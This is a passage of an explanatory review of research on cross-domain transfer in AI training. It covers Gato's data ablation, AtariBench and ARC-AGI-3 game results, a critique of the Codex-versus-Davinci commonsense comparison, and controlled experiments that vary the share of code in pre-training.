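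It is hard to tell from Gato's performance on a task which training data contributed to it, so the team ran an ablation, an experiment that leaves out parts of the training data. They held four tasks out of pre-training and trained several versions of a smaller, 364-million-parameter network. One version received all the remaining data, one only tasks from the same family as the held-out task, and one only text and images. They fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations and compared it with a network that started from random weights.

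| Held-out task | Text and images only, against random weights | Other pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | No benefit | All data best, same family second |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Worse | All data best, same family close behind |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze world | Better | Same family almost reached the maximum |
| Atari Boxing | Worse | Random weights beat every version |

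Training on text and images helped only in the 3D world, where the agent receives fairly natural-looking pictures. It had no effect or did harm on the pole and robot arm tasks, which involve no pictures. Reed and colleagues suggest that the network reused what it had learned from captions and questions about photographs. If so, the gain came from related images rather than unrelated text, although the experiment didn't test the two separately.

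Pre-training on data from the same family, which for Boxing means other Atari games, did not help. The team attributes this to Boxing looking very different from the rest of the data, and cites earlier work that found transfer between Atari games difficult because they differ in appearance, controls and strategy. If pre-training on dozens of Atari games doesn't help with another one, a large benefit from Wikipedia would be surprising. However, this result covers only one game and one way of fine-tuning, and other games might have turned out differently.

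Gato's scores give a further hint that mixing in other data did not help it on Atari. The full network matched or beat the average human in 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 of 51. Reed and colleagues attributed the gap to Gato's limited size, which they had chosen so that it could control a real robot without delay.

### General models on Atari in 2026

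Today's general models can play some Atari games without fine-tuning on them. *AtariBench* (2026) tested nine models that accept images, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 20 games. Each model received the screen and chose the actions in ten 30-second runs per game. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play was consistently near the bottom.

Specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single game, were still well ahead. The researchers could find public agents of this kind for 16 of the games, and these took first place in 14. Both leading general models date from early 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

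These scores are not evidence of distant transfer, because Atari games are among the most written-about programs in computing and the manuals that Wu and colleagues used are on public web pages. A model that accepts screenshots can connect a sentence about avoiding ghosts with the ghosts in the image.

### Games without instructions

A fairer test of general ability would use games that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, tried to create such a set in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its studio made 135 small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided similarities to existing video games. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. At least two of the ten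 people who tried each game completed it on their first encounter.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a good human player took and a is the number the model took, with a small bonus for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

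In March 2026, the best of four frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, although both lead the Atari ranking. The test stops a model after five times as many actions as a human takes, so even a slow success earns about 4% for that level. Scores this low mean the models hardly got past the opening levels.

Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder reported in August that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the official set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on an adapted one in early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It reached 100% on the adapted set-up, as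 Faisal (2026) also reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record grows too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher with the adapted set-up, using the same weights and training data. Most of the remaining errors in the standard set-up therefore seem to come from lost working memory rather than an inability to understand the games.

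GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed with the adapted set-up. ARC Prize found that the model took notes on each game in its own compact shorthand, recording positions, rules and the order of planned moves. Doing this in dozens of unfamiliar games takes a broad ability to learn rules and plan, well beyond recalling advice about particular games.

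### Why the scores do not identify the cause

A score of 70% on ARC-AGI-3 would be a striking case of distant transfer if the network had trained only on prose, but frontier models train on images, code, writing about games and puzzles, and reinforcement learning tasks in which they act and receive rewards. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to work across "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The critic Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but complained that outsiders know little about how it works.

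Some of the training data may also resemble the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate many similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Those tests represent colours by numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although its instructions didn't explain the code. For the new test, the foundation published only 25 games and deliberately made the 110 private ones different. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised individual private games, but it could still have practised on others of the same general kind.

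Adding hand-made software for exploring and planning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one public game but left it at 0% in another. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though on a different set of private games. A Tufa Labs entry that ARC Prize honoured in the summer used a small open-source language model, which played by writing and running Python code. High scores can evidently come from quite different combinations of training and software.

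To find out what prose, code or game-like practice contributed to Astra, researchers would need to run an experiment like Gato's. They would retrain the model with one kind of data left out, keep the total amount of training equal, and test each version on the same games with the same memory. Even DeepMind used a network less than a third of Gato's size for this experiment, to save computing time. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the means to repeat it for a frontier model, so the evidence about individual kinds of data still comes from much smaller models.

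## A code model on commonsense reasoning tasks

Researchers have also credited source code with improving performance on unrelated tasks. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reported that Codex, a model OpenAI had trained to write programs, beat a leading text model at planning everyday activities and mapping out arguments. Codex scored higher on most measures, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training on code, because OpenAI had built the text model from Codex, so both models had been trained on code.

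### A plan written as a program

The tasks belong to what Madaan and colleagues call structured commonsense reasoning. The model reads a description in ordinary words and has to produce a graph, meaning a set of items joined by links. One example is a plan for serving pies. The pies have to cool and someone has to open the cabinet before the plates come out, but those two steps can happen in either order. Slightly simplified, the graph looks like this:

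```
cool the pies ----+
                  +--> take out plates --> put pies on plates --> serve
open the cabinet -+
```

A language model has to write the graph as a line of text. The usual solution is a list of arrows, such as "cool the pies -> take out plates". Madaan and colleagues argued that such lists are rare in ordinary text, and that a model trained on prose would therefore write them badly. Programs, by contrast, describe linked objects all the time. Their method, CoCoGen, rewrites the graph as a Python class:

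```python
class Tree:
    goal = "serve the pies"
    def __init__(self):
        # nodes
        cool_pies = Node()
        open_cabinet = Node()
        take_plates = Node()
        plate_pies = Node()
        serve = Node()
        # edges
        cool_pies.children = [take_plates]
        open_cabinet.children = [take_plates]
        take_plates.children = [plate_pies]
        plate_pies.children = [serve]
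```

This program only has to follow the rules of Python well enough for other software to extract the links, because nobody runs it. Codex's answers nearly always met this requirement.

The researchers used few-shot prompting rather than training either model. They put several solved examples before a new problem and let the model continue the text. For planning, the prompt contained 15 complete classes and the opening lines of another, with a goal such as making green tea, and the model wrote the rest. In the Wikipedia experiments, by contrast, the network was fine-tuned on its new task.

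### Three tasks and their scores

**Everyday scripts.** In the full version of this task, the model receives a goal and writes both the steps and their order. In an easier version, it receives the steps shuffled and only has to supply their order.

In the state-tracking task, the model reads a short description of a process such as photosynthesis and records where each thing is after every step. Water, for example, starts in the soil and moves to the roots, then to the leaf. The Python version turns each step into a function and each thing into a variable. The prompt contained three examples.

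**Argument graphs.** The model receives a belief, an argument, and a label for whether the argument supports or counters the belief. It must write the chain of ideas that connects them. To link "factory farming feeds millions" to "factory farming should not be banned", it might write that factory farming produces food, that food is necessary, and that people don't want to ban what is necessary. The prompt contained 30 examples.

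The text model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which the paper calls Davinci. It received the same examples as Codex, with the graphs flattened into text. The scores for script links and state tracking are F1 scores, which combine precision p (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall r (the share of the right answers that the model found):

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

If a script has five links and the model writes four, three of them correct, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the scale used here.

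| Task and measure | Davinci, text prompts | Codex, code prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Script links, F1 | 48.9 | 56.2 |
| State tracking, F1 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Argument graphs with a valid structure, % | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Argument graphs that express the right stance, % | 10.8 | 23.7 |

An argument graph counts as valid if it is connected, has no loops, and uses at least two ideas each from the belief and the argument. A separate model judges the stance. The lead on script links is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 3.6 times its standard error, estimated from the spread across three sets of examples.

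These scores are good for so few examples, but not by the standards of the tasks. T5, an older and much smaller text model from Google, reached 75.7 on script links after fine-tuning on the full training set of several thousand scripts. It matched Codex after fine-tuning on between 100 and 1,000 scripts. The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of model. When Madaan and colleagues used the solved scripts most similar to each new problem as examples, Codex's score rose from 56.5 to 65.7. The same method lowered its share of valid argument graphs from 45.2% to 37.5%, because the most similar arguments were often near-duplicates.

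The results for writing whole scripts were less clear. Codex's wording was slightly closer to the human-written scripts, scoring 25.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, against 23.1 for Davinci. However, Davinci's score varied by 2.7 points between sets of examples, which is more than the gap between the two models. Davinci did better on structure, with 64% of its graphs having exactly the same shape as the human-written one, ignoring the words, compared with 53% for Codex. The paper calls Davinci's structure slightly better, though correcting a Codex graph took an average of 2.10 changes, about 46% more than the 1.44 for Davinci.

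That counts against the argument that text models fail because they cannot capture the shape of a graph. However, Davinci may have written mostly simple chains, which would match the correct shape whenever the real script was also a chain. A simple chain has one link fewer than it has steps, and Davinci's scripts averaged 7.58 steps and 6.59 links. The human-written scripts averaged 7.41 steps and 6.80 links, and Codex's averaged 7.44 and 6.70.

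Three of the paper's authors also compared 20 pairs of graphs for each task without knowing which model had produced which. They judged Codex's argument graph more correct 38.3% of the time and Davinci's 18.3%. For scripts, they chose Codex's graph 26.7% of the time and Davinci's 23.3%, and had no preference in the other half.

### Model against format

The main comparison changes both the model and the answer format, so Madaan and colleagues also tried the other two combinations, Davinci with code prompts and Codex with text prompts.

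| Model and prompt | Script links, F1 | Valid argument graphs, % | Right stance, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, text | 43.1 | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| Davinci, code | 49.3 | 33.0 | 15.4 |
| Codex, text | 44.5 | 38.0 | 18.2 |
| Codex, code | 56.5 | 45.2 | 23.7 |

Codex led Davinci on script links by 7.2 points when prompted to answer in Python, but by only 1.4 points with text prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. Switching from text to code gained Codex 12.0 points and Davinci 6.2. Better reasoning about which steps must come before others should have given Codex a lead in both formats, so the results fit an explanation based on its familiarity with code much better than one based on reasoning.

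The argument graphs fit that explanation less well, because Codex expressed the right stance more than twice as often as Davinci even with text prompts. The paper says that using a code model and code prompts together gains more than the two separate gains added up. This holds for script links but not for stance, where the separate gains of 8.2 and 11.1 points add up to more than the combined gain of 16.6. The "text" prompts also used a graph notation with arrows and braces instead of prose. A model trained on GitHub has probably seen such notation more often than a model trained on books. Neither model was asked to explain the order of the steps in sentences.

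In *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code*, Shin and Van Durme (2022) found a similar pattern in a different task, translating requests into formal expressions that a computer can process. GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier text model, did better when it could answer in a restricted kind of English. Codex did about equally well with either format, and they suggest this may be because the formal expressions look like code.

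But Madaan and colleagues tried several Python designs, and the most program-like one was often not the best. For argument graphs, the reported 45.2% matches the result for their "literal" design, which stores the graph inside a Python class as text with brackets and semicolons. A design with real node objects, like the pie example, gave 39.2%, barely above Codex's 38.0% with text prompts, and it expressed the right stance less often than the text version did. For whole scripts, the node design had a BLEU score of 19.0, below Davinci's 23.1, and the published result again came from a literal design. The node design was better only for script links, by 56.5 to 52.0.

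This weakens the idea that Codex handles graphs well because it treats them as linked objects in a program. It also means that Codex had the benefit of a search over formats, while the Davinci baseline used one flattened format. A similar search might have raised Davinci's scores.

In later work with the same format, a general chat model outperformed a specialist code model. *MIDGARD* (Nair and Wang, 2024) used Python prompts to extract the claims in a text and the links between them. Averaged over three collections, the general model, gpt-3.5-turbo, scored 68.5 for finding the claims and 23.7 for linking them exactly, while Meta's Code Llama scored 54.1 and 11.5. The two models differ in much besides their specialization, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of code training, but Code Llama's familiarity with Python was not enough to put it ahead.

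Nair and Wang also point out that even with the Python format, the model writes the graph in one pass, so an early mistake affects everything after it. They had the model write ten graphs and kept mainly the parts that recurred, which raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score for finding claims in essays from 67.4 to 72.3.

### Davinci's changing figures

Davinci's scores differ between the paper's tables. Its score for script links is 48.9 in the main results, supposedly with text prompts, but the comparison of prompt formats gives 43.1 for text and 49.3 for code. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

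The main table lists a precision of 50.62, the same figure that the format comparison gives for Davinci with code prompts. The main table may therefore show Davinci with code prompts by mistake. If so, Codex's reported lead of 7.3 points comes from changing the model alone, and its lead over Davinci with text prompts is about 13 points.

The F1 of 43.1 is also slightly too high. The precision is 43.06 and the recall is 41.52, and F1 cannot exceed their average of 42.3. Someone probably copied the precision into the F1 column. The error is too small to change the pattern.

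The results for argument graphs differ more between tables. Davinci produced valid graphs 23.6% of the time in the main table, 25.4% in a table of averages over three sets of examples, and 33.2% in the format comparison. Codex's rate varied little, at 45.2%, 44.0% and 45.2%. Codex leads in all three, by 12 to almost 22 points, but whether it is "about twice as good" depends on the table.

### A text model built from a code model

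*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made the first Codex models by further training GPT-3 models, which had already learned from text, on 159 gigabytes of Python. Whatever Codex knows about everyday objects such as pies and plates could therefore come entirely from the text.

Codex's developers had expected pre-training on text to make the model better at writing code. Models that started from GPT-3 did learn faster, but they ended up no better than models trained from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. Object detectors pre-trained on photographs had shown the same pattern.

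Madaan and colleagues used a later version, code-davinci-002. OpenAI has described its training only in outline, as a blend of text and code. Its predecessor, code-davinci-001, scored 29.7 on script links with the same Python design, well below Davinci with either kind of prompt, so training a model for code was evidently not enough to outperform Davinci. The models' sizes are not public, so size may account for some of the difference.

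The more serious problem with the comparison is that davinci was Codex with further training to follow instructions. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), citing OpenAI's model index as of January 2023, reports that OpenAI based text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, the Codex model in the experiment.

Madaan and colleagues took Davinci for a version of GPT-3, a natural assumption in mid-2022, when they ran their experiments, because OpenAI had not yet made the connection public. They also measured how well each model predicts Python. The losses were 0.46 for Codex, 0.63 for Davinci and 1.17 for Curie, a smaller text model, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.31 for the correct next token. They read the similar figures for Codex and Davinci as a sign that the two models had comparable capacity and the comparison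 was fair. The similarity also fits the later account, since it would be expected if both models had trained on a great deal of code.

The four-way comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of code training. Davinci had already been trained on code, so moving from Davinci to Codex removes instruction training rather than adding code training. That instruction training may have made Davinci less likely to continue a pattern of Python and more likely to write prose. Davinci's gain from code prompts may also come from its own training on code. None of the four combinations includes a comparable model trained on little code. Curie comes closest, but it was so much weaker in general that its score of only 10.6 on script links can't be attributed to a lack of code training.

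*If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what code does for language models, nevertheless cites CoCoGen as evidence that extra pre-training on code helps with structured commonsense. A page earlier, in a discussion of arithmetic problems, the survey lists text-davinci-002 among the models pre-trained on code. If that classification is right, as OpenAI's index indicates, CoCoGen compared two code-trained models.

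Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment. OpenAI withdrew general access to code-davinci-002 in March 2023 and told users of text-davinci-002 to move to a newer model by January 4, 2024. A repeat would still not isolate the effect of code, which requires training otherwise identical models on different code mixtures, as later experiments did.

### Ordinary commonsense questions

The three tasks cover a narrow part of common sense: the order of steps, the location of things, and the links between ideas in an argument. They do not test knowledge of what people feel or intend, which of two events is more likely, what a pronoun refers to, or whether an object would fit, break or float. All the data is in English. Every task also requires a structured answer, the format in which a code model should have the greatest advantage. In two of the tasks, the model is given much of the content: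 the steps when it predicts script links, and the actions and objects when it tracks states.

Code prompts gave mixed results on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Code-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 72.7% at deciding which of two steps in a wikiHow article comes first, and from 60.7% to 71.6% on WinoGrande, where the model works out which person or thing a sentence refers to. Its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 60.6% at choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, and from 92.4% to 89.8% at picking the step that belongs to a given goal. With 1,000 questions per test, the two gains are far too large to be chance. The step-ordering and goal questions come from the same wikiHow articles, but only the step-ordering results improved, so it is hard to predict from the subject which questions will benefit.

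Codex's lead over Davinci also disappeared. With code prompts, text-davinci-002 scored higher than code-davinci-002 on all four tests, including 76.1% against 72.7% on the order of steps. Script links require the same kind of knowledge, and Codex had been about seven points ahead on those. But script links have to be written out as a graph, while these questions only require choosing an answer. So Codex's advantage seems to have been in writing the answer rather than in knowing the order of the steps.

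Code prompts have since helped newer models with another kind of question, whose answer depends on conditions stated in a text. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) reports that code prompts beat text prompts in 11 of 15 comparisons, and for every model on the two sets of questions that need the most reasoning. Phi-2, a small model, gained 15 points. Each comparison gives one model both kinds of prompt, so it tests the effect of the prompt format, not the training data. The questions also test logic more than common sense, since the text supplies the conditions.

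Part of that gain came from Mistral answering more often, with code prompts, that there was not enough information. With text prompts it rarely gave that answer, and on one set of questions it never did. The researchers suggest that code helps a model keep track of which statements have been established, but a prompt that only made Mistral more likely to give that answer would also raise its score on such questions.

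## Adding code to the training mixture: controlled experiments

The comparison of Codex with Davinci could not isolate the effect of code, because both models had been trained on it. Since 2023, researchers have run several controlled experiments in which they trained similar models from the start and varied the share of source code in a pre-training corpus that was otherwise natural language. Code has mostly helped with mathematics and with tasks whose answers have a formal structure. It has usually hurt the recall of facts, and its effect on common sense depends on the test.

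### A conjecture about GPT-3.5

Much of the interest in code goes back to a December 2022 blog post by Fu, Peng and Khot, which also circulates under the title *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023). They tried to work out why OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models reasoned so much better than GPT-3. The newer models could solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. They suggested that this ability was probably a side effect of training on code.

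Fu, Peng and Khot argued by elimination. The original GPT-3 had not trained on code and could not reason in steps. A later version, text-davinci-001, had learned to follow instructions but presumably not to program, and it reasoned in steps poorly. Code-davinci-002 did it well, and so did Google's PaLM, whose training data included a small share of code. They added that a program, like step-by-step reasoning, breaks a problem into smaller steps. But they called all this correlation and said that the source of the ability was still an open problem.

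Comparing finished models cannot show whether training on code improves reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. Code-davinci-002 was trained on more recent text than GPT-3 (up to 2021 instead of 2019) and accepted much longer inputs. Fu, Peng and Khot thought it probably came from a different base model. Any of these differences could have improved its reasoning.

Open models are easier to compare, but *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) describes two problems with comparing them. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so Code Llama has had more training in total. Comparing just two models also can't show how the effect changes with the amount of code.

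### More code and more data

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model of 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two existing text-only models from the Chinese PanGu family, one of the same size and one five times as large. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers.

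| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese law | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Matching code to a question | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

The model trained on code beat the text model of its own size on every test and the larger text model on every test except logic, but most of the leads are small. The logic scores exactly match 8 correct answers out of 22 for the smaller text model, 10 for the larger one and 9 for the code model, so the code model's lead over the smaller text model may be a single question. The lead in science was 0.13 points.

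The code model also saw 58% more data than the text model of the same size, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion. Petty and colleagues note that the two also differed in their optimizer settings and in the number of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. They used different vocabularies, with 130,000 and 40,000 tokens. A text-only model trained on 42 billion tokens would have helped to show whether the gain came from code or from more data of any kind.

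The advantage mostly disappeared after instruction tuning, a later stage that trains a model to answer requests. Ma and colleagues tuned both 2.6-billion-parameter models on instructions that included programming tasks. The model pre-trained on code then scored 1.0 point higher in law and the same in logic, but about 1.5 points lower in science and in analogies. They still concluded that code works best in pre-training, because code in the instructions had mixed effects on general reasoning.

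### Replacing text, or adding to it

Petty and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of code from that of more data. They trained small transformers (374 million parameters) on mixtures of English web pages and public code from GitHub. The base amount of data was 132 billion tokens. They trained five models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

In the "competitive" setting, code replaces text and the total stays at 132 billion tokens. Petty and colleagues tested mixtures in which code made up 0% to 90% of the tokens.

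In the "additive" setting, the model always sees 132 billion tokens of text, and code comes on top:

total = 132 / (1 − m) billion tokens

They stopped at 50% code here, because that already doubles the total. For each additive mixture, they also trained a control on the same total amount of data, all of it text. A mixture of 25% code works out as follows, in billions of tokens:

| Setting at 25% code | Code | Text | Total |
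|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 33 | 99 | 132 |
| Additive | 44 | 132 | 176 |
| Text-only control for the additive mixture | 0 | 176 | 176 |

The competitive setting shows how best to use a fixed training budget, but a poor result could come from having less text rather than from the code itself. In the additive setting, the control shows what the extra training would have achieved without code. The study by Ma and colleagues was additive but had no such control.

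Code and web text overlap somewhat, because programs contain comments in English and web pages contain some code that the filters missed. Petty and colleagues suspect that a comment next to the code it describes may be especially useful for tasks other than programming.

### Sentences into formal expressions

They first fine-tuned the models on semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning. "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", for example, becomes, slightly simplified:

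```
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake(on = bed))
```

The test checks whether a model can recombine familiar parts. In the "lexical" half, a known word appears in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" may be the subject of a sentence when it was only an object in the training examples. In the harder "structural" half, a known construction appears in a new place. For example, "on the mat" may describe the subject when such phrases described only objects in training. An answer is counted as correct only if every token is right.

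Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against code mixture. On the structural sentences, its slope was 0.147 in the competitive setting and 0.165 in the additive one. A slope of 0.147 means that accuracy would rise by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code, though no model was trained on code alone. The competitive line rises from 18.6% with no code to about 26% at 50% code.

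The text-only control shows that the gain in the additive setting came from the code rather than from longer training. At 50% code, the fitted line gives an accuracy of 24.5%, about 10 points above the 14.6% it gives for the control, which was trained on 264 billion tokens of text. On the lexical sentences, where accuracy was already above 93%, additional text helped about as much as additional code. On a wordier version of the task, every model scored near zero on structural sentences.

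One explanation is that code teaches a model to write well-formed expressions. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) proposes this for small models that write tool calls, the structured requests a language model uses to operate other software. Braces, quotation marks and colons are common in code and rare in prose, so a model whose training data is 65% code should produce them easily.

Petty and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by counting how many answers had balanced brackets. In the competitive setting, the share fell slightly as code increased, while accuracy rose. In the additive setting at 50% code, the fitted lines give 66% balanced answers with code and 59% for the text-only control, so balanced brackets may explain part of the accuracy gap. But among balanced answers, the only ones that can be correct, the model trained on code was right about 37% of the time and the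 control about 25%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from working out who did what to whom, though other formatting errors could also explain some of it.

Adding code raised the final score without making learning faster. The models reached roughly their final accuracy early in fine-tuning, whatever the mixture. In the simulated walking experiments, by contrast, faster learning accounted for some of the benefit of pre-training.

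### Arithmetic, and its peak

The other test came from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. Petty and colleagues left out the tasks that test programming, and the models answered the rest without fine-tuning or solved examples.

Code helped with multiple-choice multiplication and other arithmetic, and it helped more with longer numbers. In the additive setting, the slope rose from 0.172 for one-digit numbers to 0.397 for five-digit ones. On five-digit problems, the fitted line rises from 19% without code to about 39% when code makes up 50% of the mixture. These slopes have no text-only control, so longer training may explain some of the increase.

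The gains were smaller in the competitive setting, with a slope of 0.121 for five-digit numbers. Accuracy rose until code made up 40% to 50% of the data and then tended to fall. Because a straight line fits this curve poorly, the slope understates how much a moderate amount of code helped.

Arithmetic is also closer to code than it may seem, because programs are full of numbers and calculations. Training on code may therefore improve a model's arithmetic.

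### Passives, word parts and general knowledge

Code hurt performance when the task was to rewrite an English sentence in the passive. Given "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra", the model should write that the walrus was admired by the vultures. Like semantic parsing, this task tests whether the model can recombine familiar parts, but the answer is an ordinary English sentence. The slope was −0.416 in the competitive setting and −0.263 in the additive one.

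At 50% code, the additive line gives an accuracy of 64%, compared with 82% for the text-only control. The size of this loss is uncertain because the lines start at 77.5% and 91.3%, when they should start at the same accuracy: both begin with a model trained on 132 billion tokens of text. The control also got worse with more training, so code doesn't explain the whole decline in the additive setting.

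Petty and colleagues singled out the four BigBench tasks below as ones where adding code hurt performance. The scores at 0% code are the starting points of the lines for the competitive setting.

| Task | Score at 0% code | Slope, competitive | Slope, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has | 24.6% | −0.084 | −0.097 |
| Finding the meaning that a set of related words share | 36.4% | −0.093 | −0.049 |
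| Reasoning about a fantasy story | 55.2% | −0.047 | −0.062 |
| Implicature: whether an indirect reply means yes or no | 52.0% | −0.013 | 0.006 |

The drop in general knowledge is consistent across the two settings. At 50% code, the model would answer about 4 or 5 fewer questions in a hundred correctly. Having less text can't fully explain the drop, because the additive models saw as much text as the model without code. Perhaps a small network has limited room for facts and uses some of it for code.

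The loss on implicature is too small to be meaningful. A slope of −0.013 is a drop of 1.3 points over the whole range, and in the additive setting the line rises slightly. The scores were also close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's R² column probably shows the share of variation left unexplained, rather than the share explained. It lists 0.971 and 0.997 for these two lines, but a nearly flat line through noisy scores is very unlikely to explain almost all of the variation, and the steepest lines have some of the lowest values.

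### What happened on average

With so many tasks, some would seem to improve and others to get worse even if code had no effect. Petty and colleagues used a permutation test to check how much of the pattern could be chance:

1. They calculated the slope of accuracy against code mixture for every task.
2. They shuffled the mixtures within each task, so that the scores no longer belonged to the right amounts of code, and calculated the slopes again.
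3. They compared the real slopes with the shuffled ones on several measures, including the average and the spread.
4. They pooled all the slopes and split them at random 10,000 times, to see how often chance alone produced differences as large.

For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real slopes varied much more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about twice in 10,000 trials). The upper quartile, the slope that a quarter of the tasks exceed, was also higher (p = 0.006). The average and lower quartile did not differ significantly.

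Adding code changed what the models were good at and clearly helped with some tasks, but the test did not show that it made them better on average. According to the paper's discussion, code tends to improve performance across BigBench at a statistically significant level, but the test supports that only for the tasks that benefit most.

### When the code comes first

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, also varied when code appears in training. They trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, most with 470 million parameters and some with 2.8 billion. By then, developers were already adding more code to the training data of general models, raising its share from 4.5% in Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3.

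In their main comparison, each model trained on 400 billion tokens. The last column shows the relative change in the average score on up to 11 question sets that test reading, inference and sentence completion, so an 8% gain on a score of 50 would be 4 points.

| Model | First half of training | Second half of training | Reasoning, relative to text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text | Text | – |
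| Balanced | Half code, half text | Half code, half text | +3.2% |
| Balanced, then text | Half code, half text | 90% text, 10% code | +8.2% |
| Code, then text | Code | 90% text, 10% code | +8.8% |

Models given most of their code early in training did best. They beat the text-only model even though the fixed total of training tokens left them with less text. The model that began with code alone was trained on about 180 billion tokens of text, less than half as much as the text-only model. The models with 2.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

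A fifth of the "code" in the code-only phase was in formats such as Markdown and HTML, which can contain a lot of ordinary prose. The text-only model also trained in a single phase, while the best two models restarted from an earlier phase. Training a model on text, restarting, and then training it on more text would show whether restarting made a difference.

The effect on world knowledge, measured with trivia questions, was less favorable. The best model, which moved from a balanced mixture to text, scored 4.1% higher than the text-only model. The figures for the model that began with code alone are inconsistent. In one comparison, the best model scored 21% higher than the code-first model, which would put the code-first model about 14% below text only. In another, the lead was only about 4%, which would make the code-first model level with text only.

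Aryabumi and colleagues also used a language model to judge answers to 200 open-ended requests unrelated to programming. Models trained with code had a win rate 6.6 percentage points higher than their loss rate, but with 200 requests the standard error of this difference is roughly 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

### How much code, and how good

A separate experiment compared six models, each trained from random weights on 200 billion tokens, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data. The reasoning score was highest at 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model. It held up until 75% code and then fell quickly. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the text-only model. This loss is more serious than it may sound, because many of the questions are multiple choice and even guessing earns a fair score.

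World knowledge fell as soon as code was added, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% with code alone. This fits the results of Petty and colleagues, and it makes sense because programs contain few of the facts that come up in trivia questions. The model in the main comparison gained 4.1% even though about 30% of its training data was code, so the gain depended on when the code appeared. A developer who mixed in the same amount throughout training should expect a small loss.

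The quality of the code mattered too. Aryabumi and colleagues took a model trained only on code from the web and replaced 10% of its data with synthetic Python problems with formally verified solutions. Its reasoning score rose by 9% and its programming score by 44.9%. Replacing 15% of the code with discussions of programming and with notebooks that mix code and explanations raised the reasoning score by 6.3% but lowered the programming score.

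These gains are hard to attribute to better code. The comparison model had seen little natural language, so the gains could have come just from the English that discussions and programming problems normally contain. When the synthetic problems were added to the training of a model that later trained on text, the gain in reasoning shrank from 9% to about 2%. The synthetic problems are also proprietary, so outsiders can't check what they contain.

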